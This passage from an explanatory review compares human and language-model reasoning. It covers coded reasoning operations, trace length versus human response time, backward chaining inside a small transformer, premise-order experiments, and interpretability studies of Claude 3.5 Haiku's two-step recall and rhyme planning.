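Li and colleagues also examined the order of the elements. In the large collection, models most often began with forward chaining, doing so in 36 per cent of traces on algorithmic problems, which have a fixed procedure, and 45 per cent on diagnosis problems. To find a better order, the researchers recorded which elements follow which and how strongly each is associated with a correct answer. On both types of problem, the sequence most associated with success starts with selective attention, which means picking out the relevant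 details.

This pattern resembles an old finding that human experts represent a problem by its underlying principles before they solve it, while novices work from its surface features. The pattern does not hold for the story problems in the matched set, where the most successful sequence starts with forward chaining for both people and models, presumably because the quantities that matter are already explicit in a story problem.

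Backtracking appears near the end of the typical sequence on algorithmic problems and is associated with failure there, with a score of −0.173 on a scale from −1 to 1. Backtracking may not do harm, however, because a model has more occasion to backtrack on problems that are hard for it and is also more likely to fail on them.

These associations cannot show that the order matters, so Li and colleagues tried changing it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each successful sequence into written instructions, which they placed before the problem. The five most capable of fifteen models rose from 59.0 to 64.3 per cent correct, with the largest gain, 18.8 percentage points, on dilemmas. The five least capable fell by 3.6 points. The gains suggest that capable models can follow a better order than the one they choose on their own. But Li and colleagues compared the instructions with no added instructions,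 and those for dilemmas were 1,215 words long, so detailed advice in another order might also have helped.

### What a spoken report leaves out

All these comparisons assume that human speech is a fair sample of human thought. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a limited version of this assumption in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). People who talk while they work can report what they are attending to, but practised steps run without attention and leave nothing to report. An adult who sees at once that 30 − 25 is 5 cannot say how. The human score of 0.41 for verification therefore reflects only the checks that people voiced, and they probably made others silently.

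In Li and colleagues' pilot study, one puzzle was whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They cannot, because those corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. A participant saw this quickly and ended with "So this is it, I think". The annotators noted that the 166-token transcript contained no spoken check.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens on the same puzzle. It counted along the diagonal and wrongly gave the squares alternating colours. It then wrote that it would check again, but still concluded that the board had equal numbers of black and white squares. Its final answer was right, but its argument was wrong. A labeller would credit the model, but not the person, with verification, even though only the person understood the puzzle.

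Models can also leave out checks, as Qwen did late in its Countdown training. So both scores are likely too low, by unknown amounts, and the gap between them could be wider or narrower than it is in the table.

People can also be wrong about their own reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason. The shoppers explained their choice afterwards, while Li and colleagues' participants spoke as they worked, which gave them less opportunity to invent reasons. Still, a participant may give a tidy reason for a step that began as a hunch.

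The same difficulty affects the human-written examples of reasoning that developers have used to train models. A position paper quoted in TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) argues that people who write out their reasoning are "unlikely to have direct and explicit access to those processes". A model trained on such examples learns how people describe their thinking, which may differ from how they think.

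The use of GPT-4.1 to identify operations and judge correctness is a further source of doubt. Li and colleagues developed its instructions on human speech, but it may still recognise an operation more easily in another model's orderly prose than in a rambling transcript. On a case analysis, an answer counted as correct if GPT-4.1 rated it at least as good as the reference. If GPT-4.1 is biased towards well-organised text in both roles, it will find more elements in the traces it judges correct, and some of the association between elements and success will result from that bias. This is less of a concern for the story problems, which have definite answers.

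The choice of models also limits how far the result generalizes. All fifteen are open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Larger proprietary models might use the operations differently. Six of the fifteen are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on R1's output, so they may resemble R1 more than any general pattern of machine reasoning.

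These problems would matter less if there were another record of the reasoning. Psychologists who coded spoken reports as operations checked them against independent evidence of what the person was doing. As an equivalent for models, Li and colleagues propose changing the outcome of a written check to see whether the answer changes too. Without such a test, similar scores show only that people and models describe their work in similar terms.

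### Does a longer trace mean more effort?

People and models can also be compared without labels, since people take longer over hard problems and reasoning models write more. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of a model's trace predicts how long people take, both among problems of one kind and between kinds. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that in the published version, which covered DeepSeek-R1 and seven tasks, the correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and reached 0.97 across them, where 1 is a perfect match. The higher figure compares only seven averages, one for each task, so the lower one is the better guide to individual problems.

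Such a correlation measures how much work solvers do, not what kind. A Countdown solver that works back from the target and one that tries sums at random would both tend to take longer on puzzles with few solutions.

The finding drew three critical letters, which Hu and Wang summarise:

- Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the effort setting of the model GPT-OSS-120B and found that accuracy hardly moved on five of six tasks. They also observed long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2, and concluded that length may reflect a learned habit of wordiness.
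- Hu (2026) argued that a trace may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce its next words without representing the computation behind them.
- Dujmović (2026) objected that two systems can behave alike and work in different ways.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can track the effort of thinking even if the trace is not a faithful report of it. They described models and people as matching in how their effort varies with the problem, not in the algorithm they use. This is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but it means the correlation cannot support a claim that models chain or backtrack as people do. One of the researchers also said, in an account published by MIT's McGovern Institute, that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the actual computation probably does not happen in language.

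Hu and Wang ran their own test with two GPT-OSS models, three effort settings and six tasks. Correlations between trace length and human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and barely differed between settings, which Hu and Wang take as evidence that the correlation is not a coincidence. But the settings changed the length of the traces only slightly, and almost not at all on arithmetic, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the correlation is stable.

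The arithmetic results are more informative. Harder sums led to longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons, but some of those sums had more digits or more numbers, which take more tokens to write out however the model solves them. Carrying is a better test because it adds difficulty without necessarily making the question longer. People took reliably longer on sums that involve carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. Trace lengths showed a similar pattern, more clearly in the larger model, and a general tendency towards wordiness would not explain it.

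Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which the average correlation was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for models distilled from them. Distilled models may therefore copy the appearance of long reasoning better than they copy how the original models varied their effort. This is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on distilled models, including Li and colleagues' comparison.

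Results on other tasks are mixed. In abductive reasoning, where the solver picks the best explanation of some facts, people take longer over longer questions because they have more to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) corrects for question length and still finds a correlation between human and model effort. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports no general match on 50 items built from invented words, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more on the items that took people longer.

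Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data to compare how people and models spend effort on the same problem. On visual puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming a grid, trace length correlated only weakly with human time (0.16 to 0.30). People spent about 27 per cent longer on successful attempts at a puzzle than on failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas models' traces were longer on failed attempts. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model result compares different models on the same puzzle. The contrast between people and models was less clear on a relational reasoning task.

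Wang's explanation is that people often stop when further work seems unlikely to succeed, while models keep writing. The human records partly support this, since in some failed attempts people made only a few changes to the grid. In others they made many, so giving up early does not explain every failure.

Wang also counted hedging expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me reconsider", and found more of them in failed model traces on the visual puzzles than in successful traces of the same length. In Li and colleagues' data, failed model traces contained less verification. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but their results suggest that a model can hedge more without checking more. A labeller who treats "wait" as a sign of verification would then overcount verification in failed traces.

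## Backward chaining in a small transformer, and the direction large models prefer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths through trees. By analyzing its internal computation, they showed that it works back from the goal. Labels and trace lengths cannot show the direction in which a model works through a problem. This is an early result on a toy model, but it is still the clearest case of an operation from classical AI inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information to each position in the text from earlier positions.

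In the trees, every node except the root has one parent. The prompt lists the edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then names the goal and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time, with no working in between. It has 1.2 million parameters, about 2,500 times fewer than the models that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown, and six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. There are about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> such trees, so the model cannot have achieved this score by memorising answers.

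### Climbing from the goal

In a smaller tree with seven nodes, the root A has children B and C, B has children D and E, and C has children F and G. The goal is E, so the path is A, B, E, and the first node to write after A is B.

A forward search from A has to choose between B and C, and it can't tell which leads to E until it looks below them. It may have to visit all four nodes in the bottom row. A backward search from E has no choices, because E has one parent, B, and B has one parent, A. If every node has $b$ children and the goal lies $d$ steps down, a forward search has up to $b^d$ possible endpoints, while a backward search always takes $d$ steps. Backward chaining is therefore the efficient solution to this task. A network that learns it here might do something different on a problem where many routes lead back from the goal.

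The table shows how the network handles the example. The "final position" is the last token of the text so far, from which the model predicts the next one.

| Layer | What the attention head does | Node added at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position, so that one position holds the whole edge, and copies the goal to the final position | E |
| 2 | Finds the edge whose child is E and copies its parent | B |
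| 3 | Finds the edge whose child is B and copies its parent | A |
| 4 to 6 | Have nothing left to climb | None |

The final position now holds the chain E, B, A. The node just below A on that chain is B, so the model writes B. It then climbs from E again to choose the node after B. The output alone looks like forward chaining from the root, but the model chooses each node by working backward from the goal.

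Probe results support the first row of the table. After layer 1, a probe recovered the complete edge from the child's position with a perfect score of 1.00, but scored 0.19 at the parent's position. The parent comes before the child in the text, and the model can't use later text when it processes a position.

### Swapping in activations from another tree

To test whether the network uses this information, Brinkmann and colleagues applied causal scrubbing, a variant of patching. They replaced an activation with another that should have the same meaning and checked whether the output stayed the same.

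Their hypothesis was that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that lies $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. In the example, the layer 2 head should write B. The experimenters would therefore find a second tree in which the goal's parent is also B, although the rest of the tree is different, and transplant the output of the layer 2 head from one run to the other. If that output means "B" and nothing more, the model should predict as well as before. If it also carries other details of its own tree that the answer depends on, the predictions should get worse. The score is

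$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error of the altered model, of a model that rates all tokens equally, and of the intact model. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm, and 0 means that it reduced the model to guessing.

The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. The model has six layers; the first assembles the edges, and each of the other five can climb one step. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described the heads in the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model confidently wrong, so those two heads do something else there.

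This is much stronger evidence than a count of phrases, because the hypothesis predicted what each head writes and the predictions held. However, the network trained on shuffled lists of edges, while the analysis used lists that run from the bottom of the tree to the root. For other orders, Brinkmann and colleagues have only preliminary observations, which suggest similar mechanisms with small variations.

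### When the goal is too far away

For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once. Some positions in the prompt, such as commas, hold nothing the task still needs, and the network uses them as scratch space. Each takes a node as a subgoal and climbs from there. If the final position has climbed from the goal to a node M, and a scratch position has climbed from M to the root, a later layer can join the two pieces at M.

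Replacing the contents of the scratch positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer paths. The partial paths matter when a path is too long for the simple climb to complete.

This part fits the classical term less well. In classical backward chaining, each subgoal comes from the goal above it. Here the scratch positions start from their subgoals before the goal has appeared in the prompt, and each has a usual starting node, such as node 6 for position 36. The network prepares pieces of many possible paths, some of which turn out to be useful.

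As a fallback, the model's last two heads also raise the score of any child of the current node that has children of its own, wherever the goal is. This doesn't help in the seven-node tree, because it favours B and C equally. On a long path through 16 nodes there are fewer side branches, so the guess is more often right. All these methods together produce the 99.7 per cent, and "backward chaining" describes the main one.

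### How training leads to a backward search

The limit of five steps exists because the network has to do all its climbing between one written node and the next. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a single layer is enough if the model writes each step down. In their construction, the head compares the current node with the child in every stored edge. A match scores $\alpha$ and anything else scores 0, and the head copies each entry in proportion to the exponential of its score. The seven-node tree has six edges, and the root and the goal have an entry each. At the first step from E, the weight on the correct edge is therefore

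$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 7}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is 28 per cent, so the copy is mostly noise. With $\alpha = 10$ it is 99.97 per cent, and the head copies B almost perfectly. The model writes B and starts the next step from it. The proof shows that standard training leads to this solution and that the solution works on trees the model has not seen.

Yang and colleagues also proved that one layer can learn what they call forward reasoning, which ends with the path from root to goal. But the model writes the backward path first and then reverses it. One head finds the next node, and a second switches from climbing to descending when the root appears. In this report's terms, this is still backward chaining, with a copying stage at the end.

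In both proofs, the training data spell out the path the model should write. Whether a network finds a backward search without such help depends partly on what it has to predict in training. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used star graphs, in which separate branches lead out from the start and one of them ends at the goal, so the only real choice is the first step. With two branches, networks trained in the usual way, to predict only the next token, never got beyond 50 per cent. They always saw the correct earlier nodes in training, so they learned to follow a branch but not to choose one. Networks that also had to predict the token after the next one reached 100 per cent.

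Huang and colleagues proved why this happens for a simplified two-layer network on the smallest star. The extra prediction trains the first layer to pick out the goal, and the second layer can then find the node that leads to it. Ordinary training pushes the first layer away from this solution, even though the network can represent it.

Brinkmann and colleagues' network did learn to work backward with ordinary training, probably because its trees can branch at any node, so following the edges is not enough to predict the rest of the path. In line with this, Huang and colleagues found that ordinary training made progress on trees that branch at every step, although predicting several tokens usually worked better. The benefit was small on Countdown, where ordinary training got 60.3 per cent correct and the best alternative got 64.9.

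A different method appears when nodes can have several parents, so that neither direction is easy by design. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on the way to a goal in such graphs. The successful networks worked on all nodes at once, storing for each node a set of nodes it can reach. Each layer merged overlapping sets, so if A reaches B and B reaches E, A's merged set includes E. The distance covered can double with every layer, whereas a simple climb adds one step per layer.

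Saparov and colleagues point out that a network could just as well store, for each node, the nodes from which it can be reached. Neither "forward chaining" nor "backward chaining" describes this method well, because both imply that the work starts at one end. The networks also became much less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger did not help.

### Changing the order of the premises

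Most tests of chaining direction in large models change the problem and compare the answers, for example by reordering the premises. Suppose A is true, the rules are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", and the question is whether D is true. A forward chainer that reads the rules from top to bottom can finish in one pass if they appear in this order, but needs a new pass for every step if they appear in reverse. The reverse order is easier for a backward chainer, which starts from D. A system that can retrieve any rule equally well would perform the same on both orders, whichever way it chains.

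In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Chi and colleagues ran this test on four models of the time. They counted an answer as correct only if every step of the written proof was valid. The table gives the percentage correct on 200 problems whose proofs need 12 rules.

| Model | Rules in order of use | Rules shuffled | Rules in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
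| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in order of use, as a forward chainer would. Their errors also suggest forward chaining. They tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often made up the fact it needed. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5 per cent of proofs with the rules in order of use and in 30 per cent with the order reversed.

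GPT-4-turbo scored two points higher with reversed rules than with shuffled ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the reverse order lets models chain backward. The evidence for this is thin. On 200 problems, a difference that small could easily be chance. A reversed list also keeps rules that follow each other in the proof side by side, which would help a model that chains forward too.

### Planning from the goal

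A more direct test is to ask the model for the last step first. If it chains equally well in both directions, it should do best starting from whichever end offers fewer choices, and on random problems the two directions should work about equally well. If it can only chain forward, it should do worse whenever it has to start from the goal.

In *Thinking Forward and Backward*, Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024) tested GPT-4o on graphs and on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. GPT-4o planned forward from the start, backward from the goal, or, in a third condition, forward after "flipping" the problem so that the goal became the start. Flipping requires the same search as planning backward, but the model writes the steps in the usual order. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in 200 trials.

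| Problem | From the start | From the goal | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph with two-way edges, 12 nodes | 82.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Graph with one-way edges, 12 nodes | 62.5 | 29.0 | 67.0 |
| Graph with one-way edges, 10 nodes, denser | 69.5 | 23.5 | 64.0 |
| Blocksworld | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 |

GPT-4o did clearly worse when it wrote the plan backward from the goal, and flipping the problem removed most or all of the gap. The model could search from the goal's end once that end was called the start, so its weakness was in producing steps in reverse. The gap was largest on one-way graphs, probably because the prompt lists which nodes each node leads to. A solver has to scan every list to find the nodes that lead to the goal, whereas flipping the problem makes the model rewrite the lists first.

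These results concern the order in which a model writes its steps. Brinkmann and colleagues' network would count as a forward planner on this test because it writes paths from the root, even though it finds each node by working back from the goal. GPT-4o likewise prefers to write forward, but it could still do some backward computation internally before writing each word.

### Newer models and solver-checked steps

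In recent models, the order of the premises can matter very little. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models up to 1,023 statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording all of them in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by 11.2.

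But this comparison doesn't test direction, because both versions listed the statements in random order. We would expect little change whether the model chained forward or backward. The model could also answer without chaining, because the person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement that mentions either end is enough.

Order still matters on other problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a set of logical clauses can all be true together, and compares the order in which a program generated the clauses with a random one. The order affected accuracy in every family of problems, and in one family shuffling improved it. The proposed explanation is that a run of linked clauses can lead a model to settle on the wrong structure too early. A model chaining in either direction should benefit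 from having linked clauses together, so this effect looks more like a reaction to the layout of the text than a sign of chaining.

*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on following a chain such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2 among irrelevant entries. Models that solved more of the problems with reordered premises had activations that distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86. The lowest of these was no longer statistically significant after a correction for model size. The finding fits both forward and backward chaining, because a model that looks up entries has to keep track of where they are in either case.

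*Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason backward, states that ordinary models "rely exclusively on forward reasoning". This is an overstatement even for written traces, in which Li and colleagues found some backward chaining.

Another approach is to check each written step with a theorem prover, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given premises. In *LogicTrack* (2026), Hu, Yang and colleagues have a language model translate each step into formal logic. The prover then adds the negation of the conclusion to the step's premises, and if it finds a contradiction, the conclusion follows.

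Many correct answers rest on steps that fail this check. GPT-5-nano answered every question in one set of logic problems correctly, but 24.6 per cent of its steps were unverified. Gemini 2.5 answered 99 per cent of another set correctly, but 64.3 per cent of its steps were unverified. A step also counts as unverified if the translation fails or the prover cannot decide, so an unverified step is not necessarily faulty.

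The method checks whether steps are valid, and by design it favours forward chaining. Hu and colleagues require every step to state a new conclusion from the premises and earlier conclusions. A backward step such as "to prove D, it is enough to prove C" establishes nothing new about the case. A model that follows the format will produce forward proofs even if it found them by working backward.

### How far the toy result carries over

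Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, come closest to testing large models on the task that Brinkmann and colleagues' network solved. They gave models star graphs and asked for the first node on the branch that leads to the goal, without letting them write out intermediate steps. They trained each model on problems of only one depth, so it could not build up from easier ones.

A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve problems of up to three steps. When it solved problems with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the path between the goal and the start, and moved backward along that path from layer to layer. This is backward chaining in the sense used here because the network does not abandon anything, though Xu and colleagues call it "backtracking". The evidence is weaker than evidence from causal scrubbing because an attention pattern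 does not show that the answer depends on it.

The evidence for large models comes from their mistakes. A backward search that stops too early has reached the correct branch but not its first node, so it should return a node too far along that branch. A forward search that stops too early has not yet identified the correct branch, so it should often return the first node of a wrong one. When Xu and colleagues gave fine-tuned models deeper graphs than they had trained on, many of the errors were the kind expected from a backward search, including 95 per cent of those made by Qwen2.5-7B. The share was lower in more capable models, which may have learned several methods at once, so the evidence for backward chaining is weaker in those models.

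The depth models can manage grows slowly with size. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve problems of up to five steps. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off and a few worked examples in the prompt, reached seven. Models that learned to write out the path back from the goal solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. For long chains, models can therefore easily carry out the backward search in writing but have difficulty discovering how to do it internally.

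All these graphs have only one path back from the goal, which is also what makes the seven-node tree easy. Most questions people ask language models are different, because a conclusion can usually follow from many sets of facts. For such questions, the evidence about whether models work forward or backward internally comes from a few individually traced examples, including one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from an answer the user had supplied.

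## Chained facts, planned rhymes and a supplied answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Brinkmann and colleagues could guess how their tree-climbing network worked and then test the guess, because the network had only one task. With a commercial model, researchers often don't know what to guess. The AI company Anthropic has developed a method that lets researchers form hypotheses from the model's own activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Three of their case studies are relevant to chaining.

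### How to draw an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led a model to write a particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper.

Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at one position at a time. These blocks are the hardest parts of the model to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore began by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks using 30 million features, few of them active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the block's computation.

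The imitation is never exact. For each prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the real model. They also copy the real model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The total input to a feature $j$ is then a simple sum:

$$\text{input}_j = \sum_i z_i\, w_{ij} + \text{input from the prompt's tokens} + \text{input from error terms}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of an earlier feature $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is how strongly that feature raises or lowers the activity of $j$. Each product $z_i w_{ij}$ becomes a link in the graph.

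The full graph is too large to read. The researchers drop the weak links, name the remaining features and merge related ones by hand into groups such as "Texas". The result is a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they weaken or strengthen a group in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and see whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. They settle on the names and groups before measuring these effects.

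The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from among these successes. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are. Nobody can interpret the error terms, so whatever passes through them stays unexplained. The graph also shows what an attention head copied but not why it attended to that position. Even a readable graph can be wrong, because a chain of links in the replacement model may not exist in the real one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to interventions that change the real model's output.

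Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude because its internals are private, but they can use the method on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method for models including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have looked up two facts in turn, or it could have answered without working out the state, having learned from its training text that "Austin" tends to follow sentences like this about Dallas.

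The graph contains both routes. On the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features that promote naming a capital to produce "Austin". On the shortcut, "Dallas" features raise the probability of "Austin" directly.

The interventions are evidence that the model used the longer route. When the researchers weakened "Dallas", "Texas" weakened too, but the push to name a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they weakened the push to name a capital, the model wrote something other than a capital. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied on the shortcut alone, it should still have answered "Austin".

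This is forward chaining as defined here, since the model derives a fact that the prompt doesn't state and uses it to reach the answer. But it is a very simple case, because the question specifies which facts to look up and in what order, whereas an expert system has to determine which of its rules apply. The experiment shows that the model can follow a chain internally, but it doesn't show whether the model can find one.

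### Two-step recall in other models

Later work at Anthropic tested more prompts and newer models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses a simpler tool than attribution graphs. For each token in the vocabulary, the tool finds a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely, on average across a thousand sample texts, to write that token immediately or later. Researchers can then swap one token's direction for another's.

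One prompt is a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The "spider" direction is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining trials, the model may have used a shortcut, or the direction may have only roughly matched the concept.

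Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, so the model was using the animal before it had the answer. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the "8" direction, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

Longer chains also occur. When Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out any steps, 21, 42 and 49 became the leading candidates at successively later layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the model used these values at those layers.

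The researchers also removed the ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Doing this over a wide band of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On school mathematics problems, it did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Written working can evidently hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep internally. A reasoning model may therefore do less internal chaining than these short prompts suggest.

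Smaller models often fail at two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a very easy one, which gives three people's birth years, adds three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and then asks for a year. No 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The transformers among them reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) concludes that models need a great deal of training data to learn this kind of reasoning.

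A model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which a model recalls the linking fact but its later layers don't use it. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that the second step can come too late. If a model works out "Texas" in a late layer but can only get from Texas to Austin in an earlier one, it can't take the second step. Writing "Texas" down would solve this, because the model processes every written token from the first layer onwards.

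These failures don't contradict the Dallas result, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was recalling well-known facts there, while the birth-year test uses facts that appear only in the prompt. The mechanism also doesn't need a very large model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that Gemma-2-2B's circuit for two-step recall looks similar to Claude's.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

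The next case is about writing towards a goal. The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, but only if they intervened at the line break.

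The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

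Lindsey and colleagues describe this as working backward from a goal and note that people sometimes call such behaviour backward chaining. It only partly resembles backward chaining, which looks for what a goal requires, because a line can end in "rabbit" without containing "like". The experiments show that the model held a goal in advance and that the goal influenced earlier words, but they don't show a series of subgoals.

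Hanna and Ameisen studied a case in which the planned word does restrict what comes before it. They asked Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely.

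To test whether the "accountant" features directly raise the probability of "an" because the two often occur together, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened those features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the others could change, so the influence passes partly through other features that select the article. This is closer to a step of backward chaining than the rhyme is, but it is a single step that reaches back only one word.

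### Planned rhymes in other models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built steering vectors from first lines with different rhymes and added them at the end of a couplet's first line. Steering one couplet away from "wing" and towards "light" changed its second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

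Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepared for its ending. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in such models.

That conclusion depends on what counts as a plan. All the models responded to steering on the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B showed a pronounced effect at the line break. Steering the last word changes the word that the next line has to rhyme with, so a model that used that word only when producing the rhyme would respond in the same way. The test with the deleted first line is better evidence of preparation, but a rhyme sound could influence earlier word choices without the model having selected a final word.

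In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated the information a model holds from the information it uses. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, which alone would have suggested a plan in all three. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match. In the other two, the replacement changed the rhyme only when made at the last word of the first line, so these models kept drawing on that word and did not use the information at the line break.

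Newer Claude models also plan rhymes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the "rabbit" example on Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt an activation from each version and used the difference to steer the model. Such descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the steering result is better evidence of planning than the description itself.

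| Model | Change at the line break | Lines that followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Add "rabbit" or "green" | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Replace the "rabbit" plan with a "mouse" plan | About 50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Copy an activation from a couplet with another rhyme | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | The same | Near 0% |

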